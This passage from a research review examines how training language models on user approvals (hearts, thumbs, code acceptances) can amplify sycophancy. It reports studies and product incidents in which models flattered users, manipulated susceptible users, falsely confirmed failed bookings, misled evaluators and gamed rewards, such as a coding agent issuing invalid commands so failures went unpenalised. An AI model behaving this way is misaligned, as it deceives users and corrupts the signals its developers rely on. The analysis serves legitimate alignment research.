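The reward models in these audits learned mainly from preferences. The audits therefore show that training on preferences can still produce a biased reward model, but not whether training on approvals would have produced more bias or less. Han and colleagues' model trained on heart reactions penalised valid refusals, but they had no model trained on preferences about the same messages to compare it with.

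A fair test would collect approvals and preferences from similar annotators on the same answers, train a reward model on each, and run the same audit on both. Both reward models would also have to start from the same language model. The three Skywork models in Fein and colleagues' audit went through the same training process but followed wrong suggestions on 24%, 31% and 43% of questions. If the starting language models differed, that difference alone could produce a gap of that size between a reward model trained on approvals and one trained on preferences.

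## Experiments that train a system to win approval

Audits test a reward model on answers that already exist, but a policy trained on the model's scores learns to produce whatever scores well. An error that affects only a few answers at first can therefore come to affect most of them.

### How choosing the top score enlarges an error

The simplest illustration is best-of-N sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of N answers. The winner usually scores highest partly because it is good and partly because the reward model overrates it. Suppose the merit of answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The top-scoring answer out of 100 then has an average score of 2.8 and an average merit of 2.2. The reward model therefore overrates the winner by 0.6 on average, even though its errors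 average zero across all 100 answers.

When a system picks the highest-scoring of N answers, random errors in the scores make the selection less effective, but the chosen answer is still far better than a typical one. A systematic error can make the selection favor worse answers. Suppose a user wrongly believes that Germany reunified in 1989, and the chatbot corrects the user in 90% of its answers and agrees in the other 10%. If the reward model gives every correction a score of 1.0 and every agreeing answer 1.1, the system will agree with the user whenever at least one of its N answers does, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9^N.

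| Answers generated (N) | Chance that the chosen answer agrees with the user |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 16 | 81% |
| 64 | 99.9% |

A gap of 0.001 would produce the same table, because any advantage wins. In reinforcement learning the size of the gap does matter, because the penalty for drifting from the starting policy works against it. If training finds the ideal balance between the two, the result is

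new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(βr)

where r is the answer's reward and β measures the pressure to score well. (A larger β means a weaker penalty for drift.) A gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.1β), so the chatbot agrees 23% of the time at β = 10, 45% at β = 20 and 94% at β = 50.

### When training makes a chatbot agree more

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* turns this into a general condition. Take a prompt in which the user is wrong, and let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree. Then

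change in the agreement rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers, m₀ is the average over corrections, and Z is the average over all answers. Training therefore increases agreement exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) means that a chatbot that almost never agrees with the mistake has little to amplify. If the chatbot in the example started out agreeing once in 1,000 answers, a β of 20 would raise the rate only to 0.7%.

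Under weak pressure, the condition is that agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Under strong pressure, the average can be misleading because e^(βr) gives the most weight to the highest scores. Suppose 80% of answers correct the user and score 1, 18% agree clumsily and score 0, and 2% agree persuasively and score 2. Agreeing answers then average 0.2, well below corrections. Choosing the best of 4 answers cuts the agreement rate from 20% to 8%, but choosing the best of 100 raises it to 87%. A developer who tested only the best of 4 would conclude that this reward model discourages sycophancy.

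The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, a chatbot wrote 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, and public reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and on a slightly larger share when the user challenged the chatbot's first answer by asking "Are you sure?"

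The researchers then applied best-of-N to an instruction-tuned chatbot. As N grew, agreement with users' mistakes rose on the prompts where the reward model had favoured it and fell on the others. They had measured the reward model's preference using answers from a different chatbot, so the prediction held for a new set of answers. Optimisation can therefore reduce sycophancy on most prompts while making it worse on a large minority. Across all the prompts, a chatbot agreed with users' mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before.

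The paper also derives a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

penalty = (1/β) log(m₁/m₀), or 0 if that is negative

In the reunification example the penalty is 0.1, which cancels the undeserved bonus and returns the agreement rate to 10%. The penalty prevents training from increasing sycophancy while changing the result of ordinary training as little as possible, but it doesn't remove the sycophancy that was there before training. Developers would also need a program that detects agreement and identifies when the user is wrong, and a policy could learn to exploit that program's mistakes, for instance by agreeing through selective framing. The researchers didn't test the correction, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

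The formulas for amplification apply to any reward model, whatever feedback it learned from. But the paper explains the source of the bias only for preference feedback, and its experiments don't test approval or classification feedback. The experiments show that a developer can have this problem without asking anyone to approve or reject an answer.

Researchers disagree about how much of a chatbot's sycophancy comes from training on feedback. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examines three openly documented models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, using the versions their developers released after each stage of training. It concludes that sycophancy arises mainly before preference training, in pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, and in supervised fine-tuning, when it learns to imitate example answers. The two papers are compatible, since the amplification formula starts from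 whatever agreement the earlier stages produced. But the three models went through preference training, so the finding may not hold for a chatbot trained on its users' approvals instead.

### Chatbots trained on simulated thumbs up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on approvals from simulated users. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model already trained for safety. Another language model played the user and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs down, then trained the chatbot on these labels with KTO, a method that doesn't require pairs of answers. They repeated the process with new conversations from the updated chatbot until the ratings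 stopped rising.

The labels were therefore ratings converted into approvals. Williams and colleagues did this because language models were bad at imitating users who press a button only occasionally. A conversation earns a thumbs up by outscoring the others in its batch, however good or bad the batch is, so there is no acceptance threshold. In that respect the labels are closer to preferences than real thumbs-up data would be.

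The researchers built four settings in which they expected simulated users to reward bad behaviour.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
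| Advice on trying something risky | A risky choice that the user then enjoyed | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Changing the question users are asked might not solve the problem in the booking setting, because the user can't see that the booking failed and a false confirmation looks like good service. A user who saw a false confirmation beside an honest report of the error would probably prefer the false confirmation, and a user asked to classify the booking as successful or failed would probably choose "successful".

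Not every user in the therapy setting would realistically reward a chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, so Williams and colleagues divided users into "gameable" ones, who rewarded this, and others, who preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to advise everyone else properly.

A calculation with invented ratings shows why a system trained to win approval would treat gameable users differently. Suppose 2% of users are gameable and rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while the others rate encouragement 3 and sound advice 8. Giving everyone sound advice produces an average rating of 7.94, and giving everyone encouragement produces 3.12. Encouraging only the gameable users and giving the others sound advice produces 8.02. This is just 0.08 higher than giving everyone sound advice, so a developer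 who tracks overall satisfaction would hardly notice the change.

The chatbot could pick out gameable users because the prompt described each user, and some descriptions suggested that the person was gullible. But it also learned to target users when the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. In another test, both groups opened the conversation identically, and the chatbot had to work out which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

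Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding standard safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and began steering users away from booking, which the filter was worse at spotting. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and when only 2% of users were gameable the difference disappeared. An audit with ordinary prompts could miss the problem, as these tests did, because the prompts wouldn't contain the clues that set it off.

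Williams and colleagues showed that a policy can learn to exploit approvals if some users approve of harmful answers. Their study can't show how many real users do, because they designed the simulated users to reward such answers and made the booking tool fail every time. They also did not train a chatbot on preferences or classifications for comparison. They cited another experiment from 2024, with human evaluators, as support for their results.

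### Learning to persuade evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In a reading task, the model saw a question about a long passage, chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per answer to decide whether the answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests.

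Evaluators rated their confidence that each output was correct, and the researchers counted any rating above 50% as acceptance. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, for questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model trained on judgments of single answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
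| Reading | Model trained on Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators' overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while accuracy barely changed. The trained models became better at making wrong answers look right. In the reading task, they invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently. In the programming task, they wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' tests, which made its faults harder to find. Wen and colleagues also trained other models on the correct answers. Those models' accuracy improved, and acceptance of their wrong outputs rose much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the effect.

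The study included a preference arm but no classification arm. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24.1 points with the reward model trained on single answers and by 23.5 points with the one trained on preferences. The 0.6-point difference means little, because evaluators' acceptance of the starting model's mistakes differed by 5.7 points between the two arms. The reward models were also trained on different data, the first on judgments of single answers from 8,525 examples of the reading task and the second on 38,716 comparisons of general chatbot answers. The results give no sign that judging answers singly did more damage, but they can't rule it out.

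Later work has cast doubt on the reading results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reran part of the experiment. They found that the code cut each passage so short during training that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could not check whether its answers were right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

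They then repeated the preference version with the full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, the opposite of the original result.

Chandna and colleagues blame the missing text, but one of their checks only partly supports this. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn the right answers, but the newer model or the new instructions probably account for part of the difference.

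Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human evaluations or the version trained on judgments of single answers. They examined the programming task only briefly, and there the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They report that the original team regards the limited information as deliberate, because real evaluators often can't check everything either.

Even on that defence, the experiment supports a narrower claim than its title suggests. A reward model that can't detect whether an answer is right has little to reward besides persuasiveness. The 24-point rise in accepted mistakes is therefore a poor estimate of what happens when the judge can check the answer. Chandna and colleagues still accept the general risk, and say that training on user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in deployed products.

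### Praise for improvement

Flattery and missing information distort what people think of an answer. Experiments with simpler agents show that praise also depends on what people have come to expect. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones.

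Each participant watched three runs. In the first two, the dog was either bad (it walked straight through the green squares), alright (it avoided them by a roundabout route) or good (it took the shortest permitted route). In the third run, every dog took the roundabout route. Participants responded to each step on a slider from −50 to 50, labelled from an electric shock to treats. The table gives the average response to the third run's first step, which was the same for everyone.

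| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average response |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People who had seen a bad dog praised the same step that people who had seen a better one punished. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. People gave feedback on a graded slider, but the average changed sign, so a choice between praise and criticism would probably have shifted too. The experiment did not test preference or classification feedback.

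Users' threshold for approving an answer can drift as their expectations change. Suppose 80% of users approve a mediocre answer from an old chatbot because they are used to worse ones. After an upgrade, users expect more, and only 60% approve a better answer. A reward model trained on all these labels will score the mediocre answer higher. Such drift largely cancels when users see both answers side by side, so this is one of the few cases with a clear theoretical reason to expect comparisons to do better than approvals.

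### Loops that collect praise

Praise can also mislead an agent that tries to collect as much of it as possible. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier research by Knox and by Ho and colleagues, which found that treating human feedback as an ordinary reward often creates "positive reward cycles". Suppose a trainer gives the dog +1 for every step towards the goal and nothing when it steps away. Walking five steps to the goal earns 5 points and ends the run. Stepping forward and back six times earns 6, so a dog that maximises praise will keep doing this instead of reaching the goal, for as long as the trainer keeps responding.

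The trainer judged each step correctly, because each step forward was an improvement. The error comes from adding the responses up. Ho and colleagues asked whether rewards and punishments work as reinforcement or as communication, and a trainer who praises a step forward probably means "that was good", not "do this as often as you can".

An agent that receives feedback at many steps can form such a loop, unlike a chatbot that receives a single score for a single answer. Williams and colleagues tried training on conversations of up to 10 turns, partly because longer interactions might allow more manipulation. The training was unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm than training on one or two turns, which they attribute to the weakness of their method.

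### Reading praise as advantage

TAMER, the early system that learned to predict people's scores, assumes that an action deserves the same score however the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH on the opposite assumption, that people's feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy, and V is the total it can expect if it follows its current policy from s onward. The advantage measures how much better or worse the action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation.

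Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of about +5 when the agent almost always takes the worst action, and about −5 once the agent has learned to take the best one. This fits the change from praise to punishment in the dog experiment. It also explains why trainers praise a good habit less as the agent masters it. An agent that takes the best action half the time and the worst otherwise has an average of 5, so the best action has an advantage of 5. That advantage falls to 1 when the agent takes the best action 90% of the time, and to 0 when it always does.

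COACH uses each piece of feedback to make the action it refers to more or less likely, without trying to maximise total feedback. If the feedback really is the advantage, a loop also brings no further net reward once it has become the agent's usual behaviour, because the advantage averages zero over the agent's own choices.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) applies the same rule with feedback of −1, 0 or 1, so trainers need only buttons for praise and criticism. This feedback gives the direction of a change but not its size. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant called E-COACH settles on a stable policy if the feedback equals the advantage. That is a strong condition, since trainers would have to know how the agent usually behaves. In practice they estimate that behavior by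 watching the agent, which is easier with a robot in the same room than with a chatbot whose other conversations they never see.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH and TAMER on a small wheeled robot. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that combined several skills, and it tended to forget what it had learned.

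In one test, the trainer taught the robot to stay still near a ball by giving many quick rewards, and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. The robot then moved forward, because TAMER had treated the single reward as a new, lower estimate of what staying still was worth. COACH doesn't have this problem, because any positive feedback makes the action more likely. However, one of the researchers did all the training and used techniques that suited COACH, so the test is more a demonstration than a fair comparison.

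If approvals measure advantage, meaning how much better an answer is than the chatbot's average, developers need to use them before the chatbot changes much. Training on a mediocre answer that earned a thumbs up would improve the old chatbot but might make the new one worse. Subtracting each version's average approval rate doesn't fix a dataset that pools answers from both. Suppose the old chatbot averaged 40% approval and its mediocre answer got 80%, while the new chatbot averaged 60% and its better answer got 60%. After subtraction, the mediocre answer would score +40 and the better answer 0, so the mediocre answer's lead would grow from 20 points to 40.

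COACH also does not correct for users' taste for flattery. If users like flattery, an answer more flattering than usual has a positive advantage, and COACH would reinforce it like any other improvement.

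## Evidence from deployed products

Several companies have trained products on real users' reactions and published accounts of the results. The approval signal was usually one of several rewards, so its effect is hard to isolate.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

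OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT's users. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the final model. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It doesn't explain what the primary signal was or how much weight each signal had.

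OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also included changes to memory and data freshness, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

An example with invented numbers shows how two changes that are harmless separately can together favor a flattering answer over an honest one. Suppose the primary signal gives the honest answer 1.0 and the flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If only the thumbs signal is added to the primary signal, with 40% of the weight, the honest answer still wins, by 0.80 to 0.78. It also wins if the only addition is a signal that scores both answers equally and has 20% of the weight. If both are added at those weights, the primary signal has only 40% of the weight, and the flattering answer wins by 0.04.

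Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) reported that the sycophancy seemed to stem from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI said only that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. It described no test that removed the thumbs signal and kept the other changes, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy the buttons caused.

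Before the release, OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product. The results seemed to show that users liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy, and the company released the update because users had responded well.

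The A/B metrics included thumbs ratings, usage patterns and preference feedback, in which users chose between answers shown side by side. If those choices also favoured the update, asking users to compare answers didn't expose the problem either. But OpenAI reported only the overall result of the tests, which may have been favourable mostly because of the thumbs ratings. In that case, OpenAI would have tested the model partly with the same kind of feedback used to train it, which can make a model look better than it is, as Bansal and colleagues' results suggest.

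OpenAI has since said that it wants to rely less on immediate reactions. In its first statement after the rollback, it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In August, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it uses feedback, though it didn't specify how, and that it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also said that it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. A return visit reflects more experience than a thumbs up does, but people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

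Users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, have also approved of answers that may not serve them well. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs or value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of even the most common type occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In the data from Claude's feedback buttons, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs up more often than average.

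Some users sent Claude's drafts to partners or relatives and later told Claude they regretted it. A thumbs up given when the draft appeared would not reflect that regret. However, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, and Claude may have helped some of the users who approved.

### What Meta's heart reactions predicted

Meta's experiment with heart reactions isolates the effect of an approval signal better than OpenAI's account does. Meta trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to scores from the reward model described earlier, which counts a heart as a yes and silence as a no. It then assigned users to the versions at random.

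Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the product. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a new user's first-day messages that received a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same increase for thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and for thumbs down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may be more likely both to send hearts and to return. Even if hearts caused people to return, the effect would be tiny at the rates Meta observed. Raising hearts from 0.1% to 0.128% of messages, the largest gain in the experiment, would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02%.

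The reward model predicted hearts well. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts and compared the average scores with changes in how often real users gave hearts when they tried those versions. The correlation was 0.95. None of the ten had been directly optimised for hearts, so the correlation may not hold once a policy is trained to raise its score.

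The table shows what happened when Meta did train on the scores. Each version answered at least a million prompts from users. The middle three rows come from tests on fixed sets of prompts.

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
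| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain in hearts is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%, compared with 19% to 37% for the larger gain.

Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the helpfulness model is Bradley–Terry, so its scores have no fixed zero. The gap between scores is more informative. If the gap of 0.25 between the first and last versions were the same on every prompt, the model would predict that annotators prefer the first version's answer 56% of the time. The gap of 0.07 between the first and middle versions would give 52%.

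Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated, so this loss need not come from a conflict between them. They attribute the trade-off to a limited optimisation budget, since more training effort on hearts leaves less for the other goals. Hearts and safety were negatively correlated, which fits the reward model's tendency to penalise valid refusals. But the violation rate rose by about the same amount at both weights, and the paper gives no margin of error for it.

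The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. The chatbot also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight ended some conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "sending love", and repeatedly said goodbye to one user who typed gibberish. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means earning reward through a feature associated with good answers, without improving the answers. People often send a heart as they leave a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to receive one.

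But the farewells account for little of the 28% gain. The share of messages containing "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points, so even if each extra farewell doubled the chance of a heart, the overall heart rate would rise by about 2%. Most of the gain must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone, which are harder to classify as exploitation or real improvement. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a warm tone may be part of what the user wants.

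As the earlier derivation showed, the reward model learns the probability of a reaction. A correlation of 0.95 with the rate of heart reactions in live use is therefore not evidence that the model accurately predicts something else, such as correctness. Suppose one version of a chatbot gives the wrong date for German reunification and adds a warm farewell, while another gives the right date curtly. If users send more hearts to the first version, a perfect predictor of hearts will score it higher.

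Han and colleagues found that Meta's reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, even though users did send hearts to factual answers they believed to be correct. They considered the model useful mainly for tone and style, and advised checking factuality, helpfulness and safety separately before releasing a new version.

### Accepting and rejecting code

A coding assistant proposes the next piece of code as a programmer types, and the programmer presses Tab to insert it. Approving a suggestion is therefore part of using it, whereas a heart is an extra step that a satisfied user can easily skip.

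GitHub used to treat acceptance as a main measure of success for its Copilot assistant. *Smarter, more efficient coding* (2023) advertised a 6% relative improvement in the acceptance rate. A later post, *The road to better completions*, explains that GitHub had optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. The post doesn't specify whether acceptances trained the model directly or only helped GitHub choose between versions.

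The acceptance rate favours short suggestions. Suppose programmers accept a closing bracket 90% of the time and a 300-character function 40% of the time, and later delete half of each function they accept. The bracket has the higher acceptance rate, but it adds an average of only 0.9 characters per suggestion to the finished code, compared with 60 for the function. GitHub now also measures "accepted and retained" characters, which gives longer suggestions more weight and excludes code that programmers soon delete. Its newer model improved this measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

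Retention also misses some errors, since a bug that nobody notices stays in the code. Measures of length can mislead too. An early version of GitHub's newer model, trained by reinforcement learning, wrote overly long completions padded with comments, and GitHub had to add a penalty for unnecessary commentary. GitHub says that training rewarded quality, relevance and helpfulness, so the padding shouldn't be attributed to accept-or-reject feedback.

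Cursor, a rival code editor, uses acceptances and rejections directly as rewards. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, then

expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model gets a higher expected reward from making a suggestion than from making none if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The programmer's response to each suggestion supplies the reward, so the method needs no separate reward model. Any systematic error in those responses affects the policy directly.

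This simple reward has the flaw that GitHub described. In the example above, the bracket would earn 0.65 and the function 0.15. Jain reports that Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the suggestion's size.

The training method also requires users' responses to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor releases a new version and collects fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours. This limits the effect of changes in users' expectations, but not the effect of a constant preference.

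Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. GitHub reports similar figures for Copilot's "next edit suggestions", which propose changes to existing code. The table's last column is the product of the other two. This calculation assumes that programmers had the same number of opportunities to receive suggestions and that the acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions they accepted.

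| Update in 2025 | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Cursor, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |

In the last three updates, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before but saw far fewer that they didn't want. Fewer interruptions may be a real benefit, and both companies were aiming for them. But a 28% increase in the acceptance rate could easily be mistaken for a 28% increase in useful suggestions. An assistant can also raise its acceptance rate by suggesting only what the programmer was about to type.

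Acceptance figures also don't show where users disagree. Some programmers told GitHub that Copilot made too many suggestions, while others wanted it to suggest edits immediately and continuously. A single model trained on everyone's responses has to either offer suggestions equally readily to everyone or learn to distinguish between these kinds of programmer.

GitHub trained the next-edit model using a large reasoning model that graded suggestions against written criteria, rather than using programmers' acceptances. It used acceptance rates, along with other measures, to decide which versions to release. This moves the risk of systematic error in training from the programmers' responses to the grader and its criteria, which GitHub revises as it finds new kinds of unhelpful edits.

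### Watching what programmers do next

A company can also compare the assistant's prediction with what the programmer does. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes a Copilot model that predicts where in a file a programmer will want to make the next change. The first version increased the amount of code written through the feature by 23%, but programmers rejected its distant suggestions more often than ordinary ones. The team then rewarded predictions for being close to where the cursor eventually went. The retrained model increased the amount of code further and lowered the rejection rate.

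A reward based on cursor movement doesn't require asking programmers for approval, but it trains the model to predict what they do, which may differ from what they should do. If programmers often forget to update a test after changing a function, the model will learn to skip the update too.

Cursor has extended its method to Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a process that converts users' responses into rewards and can release a new version about every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

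Composer also learned two ways of avoiding bad rewards. In one, it issued invalid commands on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because Cursor had been discarding examples that contained them. If success earns 1, failure earns −1 and Composer has a 20% chance of success, trying earns −0.6 on average, while a discarded example carries no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

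The agent also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The number of edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward. Both problems came from how Cursor turned responses into rewards, and neither requires users' judgment to be biased.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to be rewarded in a live product than on a benchmark, because real users are trying to finish a task and are less forgiving. That seems plausible for broken commands, which stop the work. The argument is less convincing for errors that users don't notice or that they enjoy. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, got a favourable response from its first users.

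### The users who say nothing

Most users give no explicit verdict on most answers, so a company has to decide how to treat their silence. Meta counted it as a no. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source imitation of Cursor's system, does too, recording a rejection if the programmer makes other edits or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. Someone who spends 11 seconds reading a long but correct suggestion is counted as rejecting it, which also favours short suggestions.

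Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, separate two causes of a reaction. A user reacts positively only if the user both likes the answer and is inclined to respond, so

P(reaction) = P(user likes the answer) × P(user responds, given that they like it)

Suppose 90% of users like a plain answer to a tax question, and 0.05% of those send a heart. Only 60% like a warmer but less complete answer, but 0.2% of those send a heart. The plain answer then gets hearts from 0.045% of all users and the warm one from 0.12%, so a reward model trained to count no heart as dislike will score the warm answer higher. More data won't correct the order, because users who like the warm answer are more likely to send a heart than users who like the plain one.

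Differences between topics do less harm. Wang and colleagues give the example of users who copy good factual answers but rarely copy anything from casual conversation. If this difference affects every answer to a given prompt equally, it leaves the ranking of those answers unchanged, as does an acceptance threshold that varies by prompt.

To measure the error from treating a missing response as negative, the researchers took three public datasets with known labels and hid some of the positive ones, as if satisfied users hadn't responded. They then trained one reward model that counted every hidden label as negative and another that estimated both factors. The first explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true labels on the three datasets, while the second explained 31%, 52% and 79%. On one dataset, the gap was about 65 percentage points when 10% of satisfied users responded, but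 only 10 points when 90% did. Meta's users put hearts on 0.1% of messages, which is probably much closer to the 10% case.

The errors also affected the safety of a trained chatbot. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, an open chatbot, with each reward model and had another language model judge its safety. On one benchmark, the chatbot scored 0.84 with the reward model that treated missing feedback as rejection and 0.93 with the corrected one.

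The correction may work less well on real reactions. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if its estimates of who liked the answer and who was inclined to respond are correct. But reactions alone are enough to estimate only the product of these two factors, so swapping the two estimates would fit the data equally well. A 0.12% rate of heart reactions could come from many pleased users who seldom respond or from a few who respond often. The simulation also set the chance of a response according to the true label, so it may not have included messages like farewells, which attract hearts for other reasons.

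The people who respond may also differ from those who don't. Suppose a chatbot sends a million messages, and 5% go to users who love an effusive tone and send hearts to 1% of the messages they receive. The other users send hearts to 0.05% of theirs. The first group then supplies 500 hearts and everyone else 475, so the users who receive 5% of the messages have slightly more influence on the reward model than all the others combined. If the other users came to dislike the tone, they could withhold at most their 475 hearts, however strongly they felt.

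This makes the 28% rise in Meta's rate of heart reactions hard to interpret. It could mean that users in general were happier, or that a small group became much more enthusiastic while many others were mildly annoyed. The group that responds can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially harmful conversations became more common in Claude's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't tell whether Claude's behaviour had changed or different users had begun giving feedback.

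A company could estimate this bias by asking a random sample of users for a verdict and following up with those who don't answer. Edits provide a different kind of information, because a modified suggestion shows what the programmer wanted instead, which a rejection doesn't. In 2026, GitHub announced that it would train on data from participating users, including the suggestions they accept or modify. But it also cited higher acceptance rates as evidence that similar data from Microsoft employees had improved its models, so it still judges progress partly by approval.

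### Whether comparisons would have done better

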